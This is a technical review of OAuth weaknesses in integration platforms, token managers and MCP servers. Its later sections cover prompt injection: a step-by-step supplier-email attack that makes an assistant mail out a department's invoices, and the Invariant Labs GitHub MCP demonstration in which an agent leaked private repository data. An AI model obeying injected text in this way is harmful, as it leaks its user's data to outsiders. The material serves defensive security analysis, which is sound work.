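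The draft therefore requires the platform to put an identifier in both the redirect address and the user's session, compare the two when the browser returns, and abandon the flow if they differ. The identifier always specifies the tool. It also specifies the OAuth provider if one tool can use several, and the customer organization if the platform serves several and its tool identifiers are not globally unique.

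The platform has to make the comparison before it sends the code anywhere. Luo, Wang and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Power Automate at the 2024 Black Hat conference (*One Hack to Rule Them All*). Microsoft's software detected a mismatch between the browser and the user who had started the flow, but only after it had sent the code to the attacker's server.

### The issuer check

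Cross-tool takeover generalizes an older attack, the mix-up, in which a client that works with several authorization servers sends one server's code to another. The usual defence is an issuer check. Each authorization server returns its identifier, called the issuer, with the code, and the client compares it with the issuer it recorded at the start of the flow. In the example, the client would have recorded the recipe finder's issuer but received the storage company's. The two would differ, so the client would stop. The July 2026 MCP rules require clients to make this check.

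In 2024 Luo and colleagues held that this defence did not apply to integration platforms. The IETF draft, of which Luo is a co-author, now accepts it there on four conditions:

- The platform has dropped the implicit grant, an older flow in which the token itself passes through the browser.
- A tool's developer registers an issuer with the platform instead of entering each of the server's addresses.
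- The authorization server returns the issuer with the code, or the platform builds the issuer into the redirect address.
- The platform looks up the server's addresses from the issuer when the flow runs.

The conditions about addresses matter because platforms usually give developers a form with separate fields for the authorization and token addresses. An attacker could enter the storage company's issuer and authorization address, but their own token address. The issuer check would succeed, but the code would still go to the attacker. A platform that uses the issuer only to fill in the form remains vulnerable. For platforms that keep such forms, the identifier in the redirect address is the better choice because it does not depend on anything the authorization server reports.

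### A signed statement for the wrong server

A malicious authorization server can also impersonate the connector itself. Some connectors authenticate to authorization servers with a signed statement instead of a secret. The statement names its audience, and several OAuth standards allow or encourage clients to name the server's token address there, even when they send the statement to another address. Würtele and colleagues describe an attack in which the malicious server publishes the storage company's token address as its own. Because client IDs are public, the server can also give the connector the same client ID that it has at the storage company. The next time the connector authenticates to the malicious server, for example to revoke a token, it signs a statement whose audience is the storage company. The attacker then uses that statement to authenticate to the storage company as the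 connector.

This is closer to theft than to a confused deputy because the attacker presents the credential, but every user of the connector is exposed. A user who believes she is approving the honest connector may be sending her token to the attacker. Under the draft, connectors should name the server's issuer as the only audience or, if they cannot, the exact address they send the statement to. Some servers accept only their token address as the audience, and for those the draft's first recommendation is a separate signing key for each server.

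### A flow that someone else started

The state value works if the connector can compare it with the session in the user's browser, but often it can't. A user of a mobile app logs in inside the app, but the OAuth flow runs in the phone's browser, which has no session with the connector. The same problem occurs when one web domain handles logins and another handles OAuth, because browsers keep different sites' cookies separate. Developers commonly work around this by putting an identifier for the linking session in the link itself, but an attacker can then send that link to someone else.

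1. The attacker logs in to the connector, starts to link a storage account and copies the link.
2. The attacker sends the link to Ana.
3. Ana opens it and sees the storage company's real consent page for a connector she knows, or no page at all if she approved the connector before.
4. The connector reads the linking session from the state value and stores the token for Ana's files under the attacker's login.

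The usual defences against request forgery do not stop this attack, because all their checks pass. The connector has no access to a browser session, so it can check only that it issued the state value, which it did. The hash and random string show that the code belongs to the same flow as the original request, which it does, because Ana's browser carried both. These defences are meant to detect ordinary forgery, in which the attacker pushes their own code into a victim's session where it does not belong. In session fixation, the code and the session belong together, but the wrong person has completed the flow.

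The IETF draft therefore requires the connector to ensure that the user who completes a flow is the one who started it. If the connector can read the user's session at the redirect address, it compares the two users. If not, it can move the redirect address to the site that has the session, ask the user to log in again, or redirect the browser again to the site where the user is logged in.

In their 2025 talk, Luo and colleagues describe the extra redirect for agents that leave OAuth to a token manager. After the browser returns with the code, the token manager redirects the browser to the agent's site. The agent reads the user's identity from her session and sends it to the token manager, along with the key that authenticates the agent's developer. The token manager checks that this is the user it created the connection for. Developers must still build this part themselves, even if they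 chose a token manager to avoid dealing with OAuth.

The extra redirect can also create a vulnerability. If an attacker can choose its destination when starting a flow, the browser will deliver Ana's code to the attacker's server. Luo and colleagues found two such cases at Microsoft. In Power Apps, the attacker could redirect the browser to a community forum page under the same domain and run a script there that read the code from the page's address. In Azure Logic Apps, an attacker could choose an older version of the proper page, which passed the code to whatever window had opened it. To prevent these attacks, the token manager either requires the destination to match the registered address exactly or keeps the address out of the browser's reach.

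Agents that run inside messaging apps such as Slack or Telegram are harder to protect, because a browser can reopen the app but cannot easily pass a result to the agent in the chat. Microsoft's Copilot Studio asks the user to copy a PIN from the browser into the chat, which shows that one person controls both. Luo and colleagues accept this for now, but in the long term they want messaging apps to accept redirects that carry the result to the agent, so that an attacker cannot persuade a user to hand over the PIN. They consider an extra consent screen at the token manager a weaker addition.

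MCP has the same gap when a server sends a user a link to authorize another tool. The company Arcade changed its proposal for that feature after Luo and colleagues reported the problem.

### Confusion between agents

A token manager can offer agent developers ready-made tools that use the token manager's own client ID at Dropbox, Outlook or GitHub. All the agents using these tools then share that ID, which creates the same problem as in the calendar proxy. If Ana consents to Dropbox access for a trusted agent, an attacker's agent on the same service gets access without a new consent prompt, because Dropbox recorded her consent under the client ID that both agents share. Luo and colleagues recommend that each agent have its own client ID and that only the platform's own agents share one.

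The IETF draft has become less strict on this point. In December 2025, Würtele and colleagues prohibited clients from sharing completed registrations between tools or customers with different owners. By July 2026 that prohibition was gone, and the section on shared consent allowed a shared registration if the broker asks for consent for each application. This rule is more practical for a service with thousands of small developers, but it relies on users to read the consent screen and notice an unfamiliar agent.

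Separate client IDs do not prevent the last attack in the table. On a public marketplace, an attacker must get a malicious tool listed before attacking other tools, but any customer of a token manager can create an agent and register custom tools for it without review. Luo and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Copilot Studio against an agent that admitted only users from one organization. The attacker created an agent with malicious authorization and token addresses and sent a link to a member of that organization. One click sent the victim's code for the protected agent to the attacker, who redeemed it and logged in as the victim. The attacker could then reach the agent's data sources and tools with the victim's permissions. The fix extends the one for cross-tool takeover by giving each tool of each agent a redirect address unique across the service, which the token manager must compare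 with the session.

### What testers found and vendors changed

In 2024 Luo and colleagues tested 25 platforms: seven for workflow automation, six voice assistants, four smart-home systems, two for language-model plugins and six others. They found 24 vulnerable, and on 19 of those the attack needed only one click by the victim. Sixteen platforms were vulnerable to session fixation. Eighteen had an open marketplace, and 16 of those were vulnerable to a cross-tool attack. Eight platforms were vulnerable to both attacks.

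The USENIX Security paper covers the cross-tool attacks in more detail. The researchers wrote COVScan, a tool that sends altered traffic through a platform's linking flow and infers from the responses how the platform keeps track of the tool being linked. Of 18 platforms, 11 were open to account takeover and another five to request forgery, and the vulnerable platforms included some by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The 2024 talk gives the same counts, so the two publications are a single body of evidence. Because the researchers chose prominent platforms, the result does not give a rate for connectors in general, but it is more worrying because these companies have the most security staff.

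The worst case combined session fixation with cross-tool takeover. For the session fixation, the researchers started the account-linking process for an unpublished malicious tool on Power Automate and sent the resulting address to the victim. For the takeover, the tool's server redirected the victim's browser to Microsoft's own login service. Microsoft's services trust one another and never request consent, and the researchers skipped the account-selection page by changing one value in the address. After a single click by the victim, they could set up a workflow that forwarded all of the victim's Outlook email. The vulnerability received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

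The researchers informed all 24 vendors. By the time of the talk, sixteen had confirmed the problem and had fixed it or were fixing it. Google's fix took two weeks.

The 2025 study dealt with token managers and similar services. Luo and colleagues examined seven, two of them Microsoft's, and found 16 vulnerable cases.

| Attack | Cases found | Repaired by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | 5 | 2 |
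| Open choice of the extra redirect's destination | 2 | 2 |
| Client ID confusion | 3 | 1 |
| Cross-agent account takeover | 6 | 3 |

Microsoft had repaired all of its cases. Eight cases in three other services remained open, including a session fixation case that was being repaired. Both Microsoft services were already secure against session fixation. Microsoft had published an advisory on that attack in 2018, so the weakness was publicly known when the newer services were built on the same design without the protection.

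In *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 40 vendors were open to session fixation. They also found confused deputy flaws between customers at eight providers of outsourced OAuth. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, is among those that have adopted their countermeasures.

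## Tokens meant for one service and used at another

A connector can store every credential under the right user and still let a token be misused. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, so any service that receives one could present it to another service. Two mistakes allow this. A service can fail to check a token's audience and accept one that the authorization server issued for a different service. A connector can also forward the token it received from its caller, unchanged, to the next service, which is called token passthrough. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance discusses both under the heading of token passthrough, but a service can make either mistake without the other.

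### One authorization server and three services

Suppose the firm in the invoice example replaces its chat connector with an MCP server that employees' AI assistants call. The firm runs its own authorization server, and three services accept that server's tokens: the invoice connector, a meeting-notes tool from a small vendor, and the accounting system. The accounting system now has an entry for each of the 200 employees. Ana's assistant holds one token for the notes tool and another for the invoice connector.

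The notes vendor receives Ana's notes token whenever her assistant saves a summary. Someone at the vendor, or an intruder in its systems, presents that token to the connector. The connector verifies the signature, finds that the token has not expired and identifies Ana, but it does not check the token's audience. It then uses its own service account to read invoice 7-031 and returns the invoice. Ana let her assistant use the notes tool, but nobody gave the notes vendor access to invoices. The accounting system logs a read by the service account, just as it would for a proper request from Ana.

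Checking the scope may not help. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, points out that a scope typically describes the kind of access and not where the client will use it. If the notes tool and the connector both use a scope called "read", the notes token passes that check too.

Now suppose the connector checks the audience correctly but has no service account, so it forwards Ana's token to the accounting system. This works only if the accounting system skips the audience check and accepts a token issued for the connector. The accounting vendor also receives a token that passes the connector's audience check, because it was issued for the connector. If the connector gives access to the contract archive too, an intruder at the vendor can present Ana's token to the connector and read every contract she is allowed to read.

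The accounting log is misleading in a different way here because it shows Ana, and perhaps her assistant's client ID, but not the connector that sent the request. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that such logs make incidents harder to investigate.

Passthrough can also begin with the assistant, which may give the connector a token issued for the accounting system. If the connector cannot read that token, it cannot tell which application is calling. Anyone with a stolen accounting token can then send requests through the connector. The thief benefits if the accounting system applies looser limits to traffic from the connector or assumes that the connector has already validated the token.

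A little notation shows that passthrough always depends on a weakness somewhere. Let aud(*k*) be the set of services for which the authorization server issued token *k*. A service *s* that checks the audience accepts *k* only if

*s* ∈ aud(*k*).

If the connector *c* forwards the token *k* to the target *t*, and both services check its audience, the request succeeds only if aud(*k*) contains both *c* and *t*. Either service can then use the token at the other. Passthrough therefore works only if a service skips the check or the token is valid at both.

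Developers forward tokens anyway because the connector then needs no stored credential of its own, and the target receives the user's identity instead of that of a shared service account. Passthrough therefore appears to remove two of the five conditions. A separate token for the target can give the same benefits without letting several services use the same token.

### How audience restriction works

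For Ana's assistant and the invoice connector, the process has five steps:

1. The assistant requests a token from the firm's authorization server and names the connector in a field called the resource parameter. The value is normally the connector's web address, as specific as the client can make it.
2. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token for that service. It can refuse a service it does not know, and it can tell Ana which service the assistant wants to reach.
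3. The server issues a token with the connector as its audience. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed sets of named statements called claims, and the claim for the audience is "aud". If the token is an opaque string, the connector can ask the authorization server about it and receive the audience in the reply.
4. The assistant sends the token to the connector with every request.
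5. The connector compares the audience with its own identifier and refuses the request if they do not match.

With this in place, the notes vendor's attempt fails at step 5, since the notes token has the notes tool as its audience.

The process needs all three parties to cooperate, but the general standard does not require them to. Campbell and colleagues make the resource parameter optional for clients and only recommend that authorization servers restrict the token's audience to the resource the client names. An authorization server that ignores the parameter may issue a token with a broad audience or none. McGuinness and Hanson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, propose that the server return the resource along with the token so that the client can confirm where the token is valid. Their proposal is an individual draft, not a standard.

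A token's audience also has to be narrow enough. Suppose one vendor hosts connectors for two customers, Alder and Birch, under the same address. If tokens name only that address, a token for Birch's connector also works at Alder's. Campbell and colleagues therefore recommend using an address that identifies the customer.

Tokens with several audiences bring back the original problem, because each recipient can use the token at all the others. They also carry more rights than the client wanted. A client that needs to read contacts and write calendar entries could request read and write scopes for both services, but the token would also let it write contacts and read calendar entries. It is safer to get the user's approval for both services once and then request two tokens, each with one audience and one scope. The standard gives an example of this in which the client gets the second token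 by using a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens.

A client can also send a correctly restricted token to the wrong service. If the resource value is the service's web address, the client can check that the service it is about to contact controls that address. If the value is an abstract name, the client has to confirm the match another way, or a malicious service may receive tokens meant for an honest one.

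### The MCP rules from March 2025 to July 2026

The MCP specification is stricter than the general standard, but it became so only with its revision of June 2025.

| Revision | Client must name the server when requesting a token | Server must check the audience | Forwarding the client's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | No | No rule of its own, only a reference to OAuth 2.1's validation rules | No explicit ban |
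| 18 June 2025 | Yes, in both the authorization and the token request | Yes | Forbidden |
| 25 November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| 28 July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |

The March text by Model Context Protocol (2025) described the safe arrangement used in the calendar proxy, where the MCP server keeps the other company's token and issues its own to the AI application. But it presented this as one possible flow and advised developers only to "consider security implications of token chaining".

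The June revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) separated the MCP server from the authorization server and introduced the resource parameter, the audience check and the ban on forwarding tokens. One sentence mistakenly required authorization servers, instead of MCP servers, to accept only tokens valid for their own resources. The November revision corrected this and otherwise kept the token rules.

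The July 2026 revision did not change these rules. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new requirement on audiences or forwarding. Its additions include the issuer check that defends against mix-ups. Clients must also store their own credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and may not reuse them at a different one. The requirements about audiences were already 13 months old, although Dissanayaka describes the release as a decisive hardening that turned lessons from audience confusion into firm requirements. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) more accurately describes the release as clarifying established OAuth practice.

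Authorization is optional in all four revisions, so a server that accepts requests without any token breaks none of these token rules. For servers that do use authorization, Model Context Protocol specifies that the resource parameter binds tokens to their audience only when the authorization server supports it. The client must send the parameter regardless, and the MCP server must reject any token that does not list the server as its audience, unless it can confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it. An operator whose authorization server ignores the parameter must therefore confirm the audience another way, change authorization servers or break the rule.

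### A separate token for the accounting system

The specification requires an MCP server that calls another service to use a separate token, issued by that service's authorization server. The simplest option is the connector's own token, obtained with its client ID and secret, as in the original invoice example. This token has the correct audience, but the accounting system again checks only the connector's permissions.

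Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to obtain a token that also identifies the user. When Ana asks for invoice 7-031, the exchange works as follows:

1. The assistant calls the connector with a token issued for the connector, and the connector checks it.
2. The connector sends this token to the authorization server as the subject token, which shows on whose behalf it is asking. It names the accounting system as the target and authenticates with its own ID and secret.
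3. The authorization server validates the token, applies its policy and issues a new token for the accounting system. In the standard's example, the new token is valid for one minute.
4. The connector presents the new token to the accounting system, which checks the audience and then looks up what Ana may read.

The connector does send Ana's token on in step 2, but to the authorization server that issued it. The connector's own ID and secret matter there because, if the server let anyone exchange a token, a thief with one stolen token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

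The new token can have either of two meanings. Under impersonation, it identifies only Ana, and within the rights it covers the accounting system cannot distinguish the connector from her. Under delegation, the token identifies Ana as the person on whose behalf the request comes and the connector as the program acting for her. For delegation, the connector also sends an actor token that identifies itself, and the authorization server decides whether to issue a token with both names. Its claims might look like this:

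```json
{
  "iss": "firm-authorization-server",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1791367260,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-connector" }
}
```

The issuer is "iss", the subject is "sub", and the actor is "act". The expiry time, "exp", is in seconds since the start of 1970 and here is 10:01 UTC on 7 October 2026. An impersonation token for the same request would be identical but without the "act" claim.

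| | Connector's own token | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | invoice-connector | ana | ana |
| Actor | none | none | invoice-connector |
| Audience | accounting-system | accounting-system | accounting-system |
| What the accounting system can log | The connector | Ana | Ana, through the connector |
| If Ben asks for invoice 7-031 | Returns it, unless the connector checks Ben's rights | Refuses | Refuses |
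| Separate rules for the connector and for the user | Only the connector is visible | Not possible | Possible |

The last row matters when an employee has wide permissions. Suppose Ana is also allowed to approve payments. With a delegated token, the accounting system can let her approve them when she logs in herself and refuse when a connector acts for her. With an impersonation token, only the scope can prevent the connector from approving payments.

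Delegation is also better for investigations, provided the accounting system records the actor. If the connector uses an impersonation token and someone tricks it into reading Ana's invoices, the log looks as if Ana read them herself.

Calls often pass through more than one program. If the firm puts an agent gateway in front of the connector, the actor claim can name the connector as the current actor and contain a second actor claim naming the gateway as the earlier one. Jones and colleagues allow the accounting system to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main claims, with earlier actors included for information. A firm that distrusts a particular gateway must therefore block it at the authorization server or the connector.

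The authorization server can also restrict who may act for whom. Ana's original token can contain a "may_act" claim that names the connector as a permitted actor. If the notes tool tried to exchange the same token, the authorization server could refuse because the claim does not name that tool. The standard defines this claim but leaves its use to each deployment.

With either impersonation or delegation, the target no longer checks only the connector. The accounting system checks Ana's rights against its own records, so the connector doesn't need to know them. The connector also no longer needs a standing credential that can read all 4,000 invoices, because it can obtain a token for Ana, though only when it has one from her. But an overnight job runs with no user present, and the refresh token that the standard allows for such cases gives the connector a standing credential again. Pooling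 also remains, so a bug that uses Ana's token in the exchange for Ben's request still opens her folder to him.

The exchange also does not tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling Ana's original token at two minutes past ten does not necessarily cancel the token the connector obtained with it. This hardly matters when the new token lasts one minute, but a token in another example in the same standard lasts an hour. A firm that uses such tokens needs a separate way to pass on revocations.

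### Access across two authorization servers

In the example so far, the accounting system accepts tokens from the firm's authorization server. If the accounting vendor accepts only tokens from its own authorization server, the firm cannot issue one for it. The identity-assertion grant addresses this case by combining token exchange with an existing OAuth method that uses a signed statement instead of an authorization code.

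Suppose the connector signs employees in through the firm's identity provider, the service that manages their logins. When Ana signs in, the connector receives a signed statement of who she is. It then obtains access in three steps:

1. The connector sends the statement to the firm's identity provider and requests a grant for the accounting vendor's authorization server.
2. The identity provider checks whether the firm allows this employee to use the accounting system through this connector. If so, it returns a short-lived signed grant with the vendor's authorization server as its audience.
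3. The connector presents the grant to that server, which verifies it, finds Ana's account and issues its own access token for the accounting system.

Nobody sends the firm's login token to the accounting system, and each signed object has one intended recipient. Ana sees no consent screen because the firm's administrator has made the decision for her. The firm avoids creating 200 separate account links, as the IT department wanted, so an attacker has no chance to interfere with the linking. The two companies still have to agree which account belongs to "ana", and the vendor has to trust the firm's identity provider to identify the firm's employees.

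The Model Context Protocol (MCP) ecosystem now has support for the identity-assertion approach, but there is little evidence that it is used. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts standards for AI agents, lists an extension that applies the approach to MCP, called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, among the additions in the July 2026 release candidate. The extension gives vendors a common method to adopt, but authorization extensions are optional in MCP, so the listing doesn't show how many vendors have adopted it.

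Delegation across company boundaries is less settled. McGuinness writes in an April 2026 draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards define no consistent way to represent an acting program across signed grants and access tokens. The accounting vendor's server might therefore issue a token that identifies Ana but omits the connector's name. The draft proposes a common format.

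### How many servers follow the rules

The available figures are for OAuth use, which is necessary but far from sufficient for following the token rules. In the survey of live remote MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, about 30% used OAuth. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports a much lower figure, 8.5%, which it attributes to the security firm Astrix and takes from a Microsoft team's post. Different samples could explain the gap. For example, counting local servers, to which the OAuth rules do not apply, would lower the share.

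The November 2025 revision of the specification calls authorization optional and says that web-based servers which support it "should" conform. Many servers without OAuth may be badly protected, but they are not violating the specification. The text therefore does not support Hyrax's conclusion that most deployments broke the rules even before July 2026, which assumes that the revision made OAuth mandatory for servers reached over the web.

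Evidence about the audience check itself is even weaker. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, calls the resource parameter and the server's audience check "still widely omitted" but gives no figures, and may mean that published guides omit them. Dissanayaka calls audience confusion the most common exploit in production, also without figures. Both claims are plausible, since a server that skips the check still works in ordinary use and its developer gets no error message.

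An outsider with one account could test this fairly easily by obtaining tokens for two services that share an authorization server, swapping them and seeing whether either service accepts the wrong one. Passthrough is harder to detect from outside, because only the connector's operator and the target can see which token the connector sends.

### What a correct audience does not prove

A token's audience shows which service the token is for, but checking it doesn't stop that service from acting for the wrong user. The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so a server that has to remember a task over several calls now gives the client a handle, a string that the client sends back as an ordinary argument. If Ben obtains the handle of Ana's task, he can send it with his own valid token. The token has the correct audience and identifies Ben, but a connector that looks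 up only the handle will continue Ana's task for him. The protocol therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication and recommends that they store each task under the user ID from the verified token.

A correct token also does not prove that the user wanted a particular action. Suppose Ana's assistant reads an email containing a prompt injection, text written to make a language model follow it as an instruction. The assistant then asks the connector for all 100 invoices of department 7 and copies them into a shared meeting note. The assistant's token has the right audience, so the connector exchanges it for a delegated token that identifies Ana and the connector. The accounting system finds that Ana may read each invoice and logs 100 reads by Ana through the connector, although she asked for none of them.

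As Dissanayaka points out, OAuth records a user's consent when she grants access, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. Permissions can also accumulate. Under the July 2026 rules, a client that needs another scope should request it together with those it requested before. An assistant that once needed permission to approve a payment may therefore still have it when it next reads an email. Dissanayaka notes that each extension is a separate event the firm can audit, but a user may approve it by reflex because the agent asked.

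A shorter token lifetime or a narrower scope would limit what the assistant could do when following the email's instructions. But to refuse the 100 reads, the accounting system would need information about what Ana had asked for, and none of the claims in her token contains that.

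## Connectors and gateways driven by a language model

In an ordinary connector, a programmer decides in advance which requests the software can send and where each value comes from. The invoice connector can only copy an invoice number from Ana's chat message into one fixed request. In an AI agent, a language model receives descriptions of the available tools, reads whatever text the task brings in, and outputs the name of a tool and the values for the call. The surrounding program then executes the call with credentials that Ana or her firm supplied.

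*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists three ways in which such an agent differs from Hardy's compiler. The agent chooses actions probabilistically, based on all the text the model has read, whereas the compiler always opened the named file. Its authority comes from several parties, such as the user, the firm that configured it and any other agents that take over parts of the task. The improper request can also arrive in a document, an email or a tool's reply, whereas Hardy's user had to type a command. This last difference matters most, because anyone who can get text in front of the agent is now a possible attacker, even without an account.

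The same review traces one attack through an inbox:

1. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text requests an action with consequences, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The agent hands this request to a second agent that deals with finance, but does not pass on the restriction that the task was only to read.
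5. The tool behind the second agent receives a valid credential and carries out the action.
6. The service at the end authenticates its caller but cannot tell that a message made the agent exceed what the user had delegated.

Engineers can repair step 4 by having the first agent obtain a read-only token for the second, for example by token exchange. The payment then fails in step 5 whatever the message contains. This works because a scope can allow reading, which the task requires, without allowing payment, which the attack requires. It doesn't stop an attack that needs only permissions the user has already given the agent for her own work.

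### Permissions that the user really has

Suppose Ana's assistant reaches her mailbox and the invoice connector through the firm's agent gateway. She uses the assistant every day to read mail, look up invoices and send replies, and she has authorized all three. She asks it to summarize a message from a supplier. One paragraph of the message is a prompt injection addressed to AI assistants, requesting a copy of every invoice in her department's folder "for reconciliation".

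1. The assistant calls the mail tool with Ana's token and receives the message.
2. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and produces calls for invoices 7-001 to 7-100.
3. The connector exchanges Ana's token for a delegated one, as before, and the accounting system returns all 100 invoices because she may read them.
4. The model produces a call to the mail tool with the supplier's address and the 100 invoices. Ana may send mail, so the mail system sends it.

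The supplier now has its competitors' prices. Every credential belonged to the right user, and every token had the right audience.

All five conditions that exposed the original connector still hold for whoever wrote the paragraph, because the 101 calls in steps 2 to 4 carry out that person's wish. The assistant's access to Ana's tokens is a standing credential, and the accounting system checks the rights of the deputy, which are Ana's. Nobody has recorded what the supplier may read, one model processes the text of both parties together, and requests are still made by name. Four of the conditions seem to have gone only if Ana is counted as the originator, because the connector has no standing credential of its own, the accounting system checks Ana and has her rights on record, and no other employee shares her token. Checking the user therefore prevents Ana from reading Ben's folder but does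 not prevent the supplier from reading hers.

### An "inherently confusable deputy"

In December 2025, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued that engineers should expect this failure to persist. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). His argument has five steps:

1. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. A database processes commands and data differently, so developers can remove the flaw at its root with parameterized queries, which pass the user's text in a form that the database never treats as a command.
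2. A language model has no such difference to build on. Developers join their instructions and outside text into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all of it.
3. Detectors, special training and markers around outside text therefore impose a distinction on a technology that does not contain it. They make attacks harder, but total mitigation may never be possible.
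4. The better comparison is with a confused deputy. Engineers can repair an ordinary one, but a model is "inherently confusable".
5. Designers should therefore reduce the likelihood and the impact of attacks, and should reconsider using a model at all where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The second step is sound for current models, and David C limits it to those. The third does not strictly follow, because a model might learn to make a distinction that its design does not enforce. Only tests can show how reliably it does so. The practical reason for pessimism is that attackers can keep trying. If 2% of injected messages succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

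Comparison with Hardy's compiler shows what the fourth step adds. The compiler's programmers knew whose authority they meant to use for each file, but the operating system gave them no way to specify it. A system that does, for instance through capabilities, lets a careful programmer eliminate the confusion permanently.

Suppose a gateway offered a model the same facility, a field in every tool call that names the party the model is acting for. The model would fill in that field from the same mixture of texts, and the supplier could write that its paragraph came from Ana. The compiler already distinguished between the parties it acted for and needed only a way to pass that distinction on. A model does not distinguish between them reliably, so the field would not be enough. Hardy objected that Tymshare's hat-switching call depended on a programmer choosing the right authority every time, and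 the objection is stronger when a model makes the choice.

Krakauer and Schaad (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Where Does MCP Security End?* They argue that Hardy's case had a deterministic fix for a deterministic system, but that no equivalent exists for a language model, because its responses to identical inputs can vary and nobody can inspect its reasoning. The variation is the weaker reason, since a model that always obeyed injected text would be predictable but no safer.

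The system around a language model need not share the model's limitations. Hardy looked for the fix in how the system grants access, and did not want the compiler to judge file names. David C likewise recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party.

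The rule can be written with the sets of entitlements used earlier. Let *A* be the set of parties whose text the model has read, and *C*(*p*) the set of actions that party *p* is entitled to cause. The agent may then perform an action *a* only if

*a* ∈ *C*(*p*) for every *p* in *A*.

In the example, *A* contains Ana and the supplier. The supplier has no right to cause any reading of Ana's folder, so all 100 reads fail, but the assistant can still show Ana a summary. The rule also blocks legitimate tasks. If Ana asks the assistant to read the supplier's message and file the attached invoice, the task fails because the supplier has no right to write to the accounting system. Requiring both authorities at Tymshare would have had the same drawback, since it would have stopped the compiler from writing its own statistics.

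Someone other than the model also has to keep *A* correct. Memory makes this harder, because an assistant may save a note taken from the supplier's message and a week later mistake it for one of its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends labeling stored text with its source.

### Is prompt injection a confused deputy problem?

Ana's case is a confused deputy under the four-question test for new cases. The connectors presented the permissions, the supplier's text determined the action and its target, the supplier had no right to cause that action, and the accounting system would have refused a direct request from the supplier.

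The review gives a practical reason for calling prompt injection a confused deputy problem. If injection is a misuse of authority, the remedy is to require an independent check before any untrusted text can lead to a privileged action. The severity of an attack then depends on the agent's permissions at that moment, not on how clever the text is. If injection were instead a failure to understand language, the remedy would be a better classifier, and attackers and defenders would keep outdoing each other.

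If the browser is a confused deputy in cross-site request forgery, the same reasoning covers the assistant, even though the supplier's role does not fit two definitions of the problem. Gallo's requires a request to the deputy, and the one by Siu and colleagues requires an authenticated user. The supplier is not an authenticated user and only sent Ana an email, which anyone may do. But the attacker in cross-site request forgery also makes no request to the deputy and only puts up a page, which the victim's browser then opens.

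A website protects its forms with an unpredictable value that other sites' pages cannot read. This defence does not work inside a model, because the model processes the supplier's text together with Ana's instructions and can use any secret it has been given as easily for either. A closer parallel is an attacker's script running within the site's own pages, which defeats the defence because it can read the form value.

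The name can also mislead. Engineers often fix a confused connector by having it act with the user's own permissions. This handles Ben's request for invoice 7-031, but the firm may wrongly believe that it also handles the supplier's message.

Many prompt injections involve no permission. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for a screening model to approve it. If the model only produces a score for a recruiter to read, it performs no privileged operation, and the harm is a wrong answer. The term "confused deputy" is accurate for injections that lead to an action the text's author could not have taken, provided that engineers treat the author as the requester.

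### The GitHub MCP server

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security firm Invariant Labs, documents an attack of this kind on a widely used connector. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and its MCP server lets an AI application work in them through the user's account. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public GitHub repository.

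1. The researchers posted an issue in the Pacman repository. According to Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, its text lamented that the project's author was not widely recognized. As a remedy, it called for reading the README files, or introductory notes, of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter.
2. The account's owner asked the model Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the public repository's open issues.
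3. The agent read the issue, fetched data from the private repositories and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change, in the public one.

Anyone could then read the pull request, which contained the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and their salary.

The server had no bug, and the token served only the person it belonged to. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also attributes the access to the server acting through the user's account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. The researchers attacked their own data and showed that the attack worked with one model in May 2025. They gave no success rate, and the case does not show that anyone used the attack against a real victim.

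Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack needs a user who approves everything. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". Ana's case shows why, since one summary would bring up more than 100 prompts if she had to confirm every call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends asking only at points that matter and showing the operation, its values and the sources that influenced it.

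Willison attributes the leak to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that breaks this combination by raising a violation if an agent's calls in one session name more than one repository. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated leak, and nobody has to judge whether a text is malicious. But it would also block a developer from comparing two of her own repositories, and it would not prevent injected text from causing unwanted changes within a single repository. Invariant Labs sells the product that enforces the rule, but the reasoning does not depend on that product.

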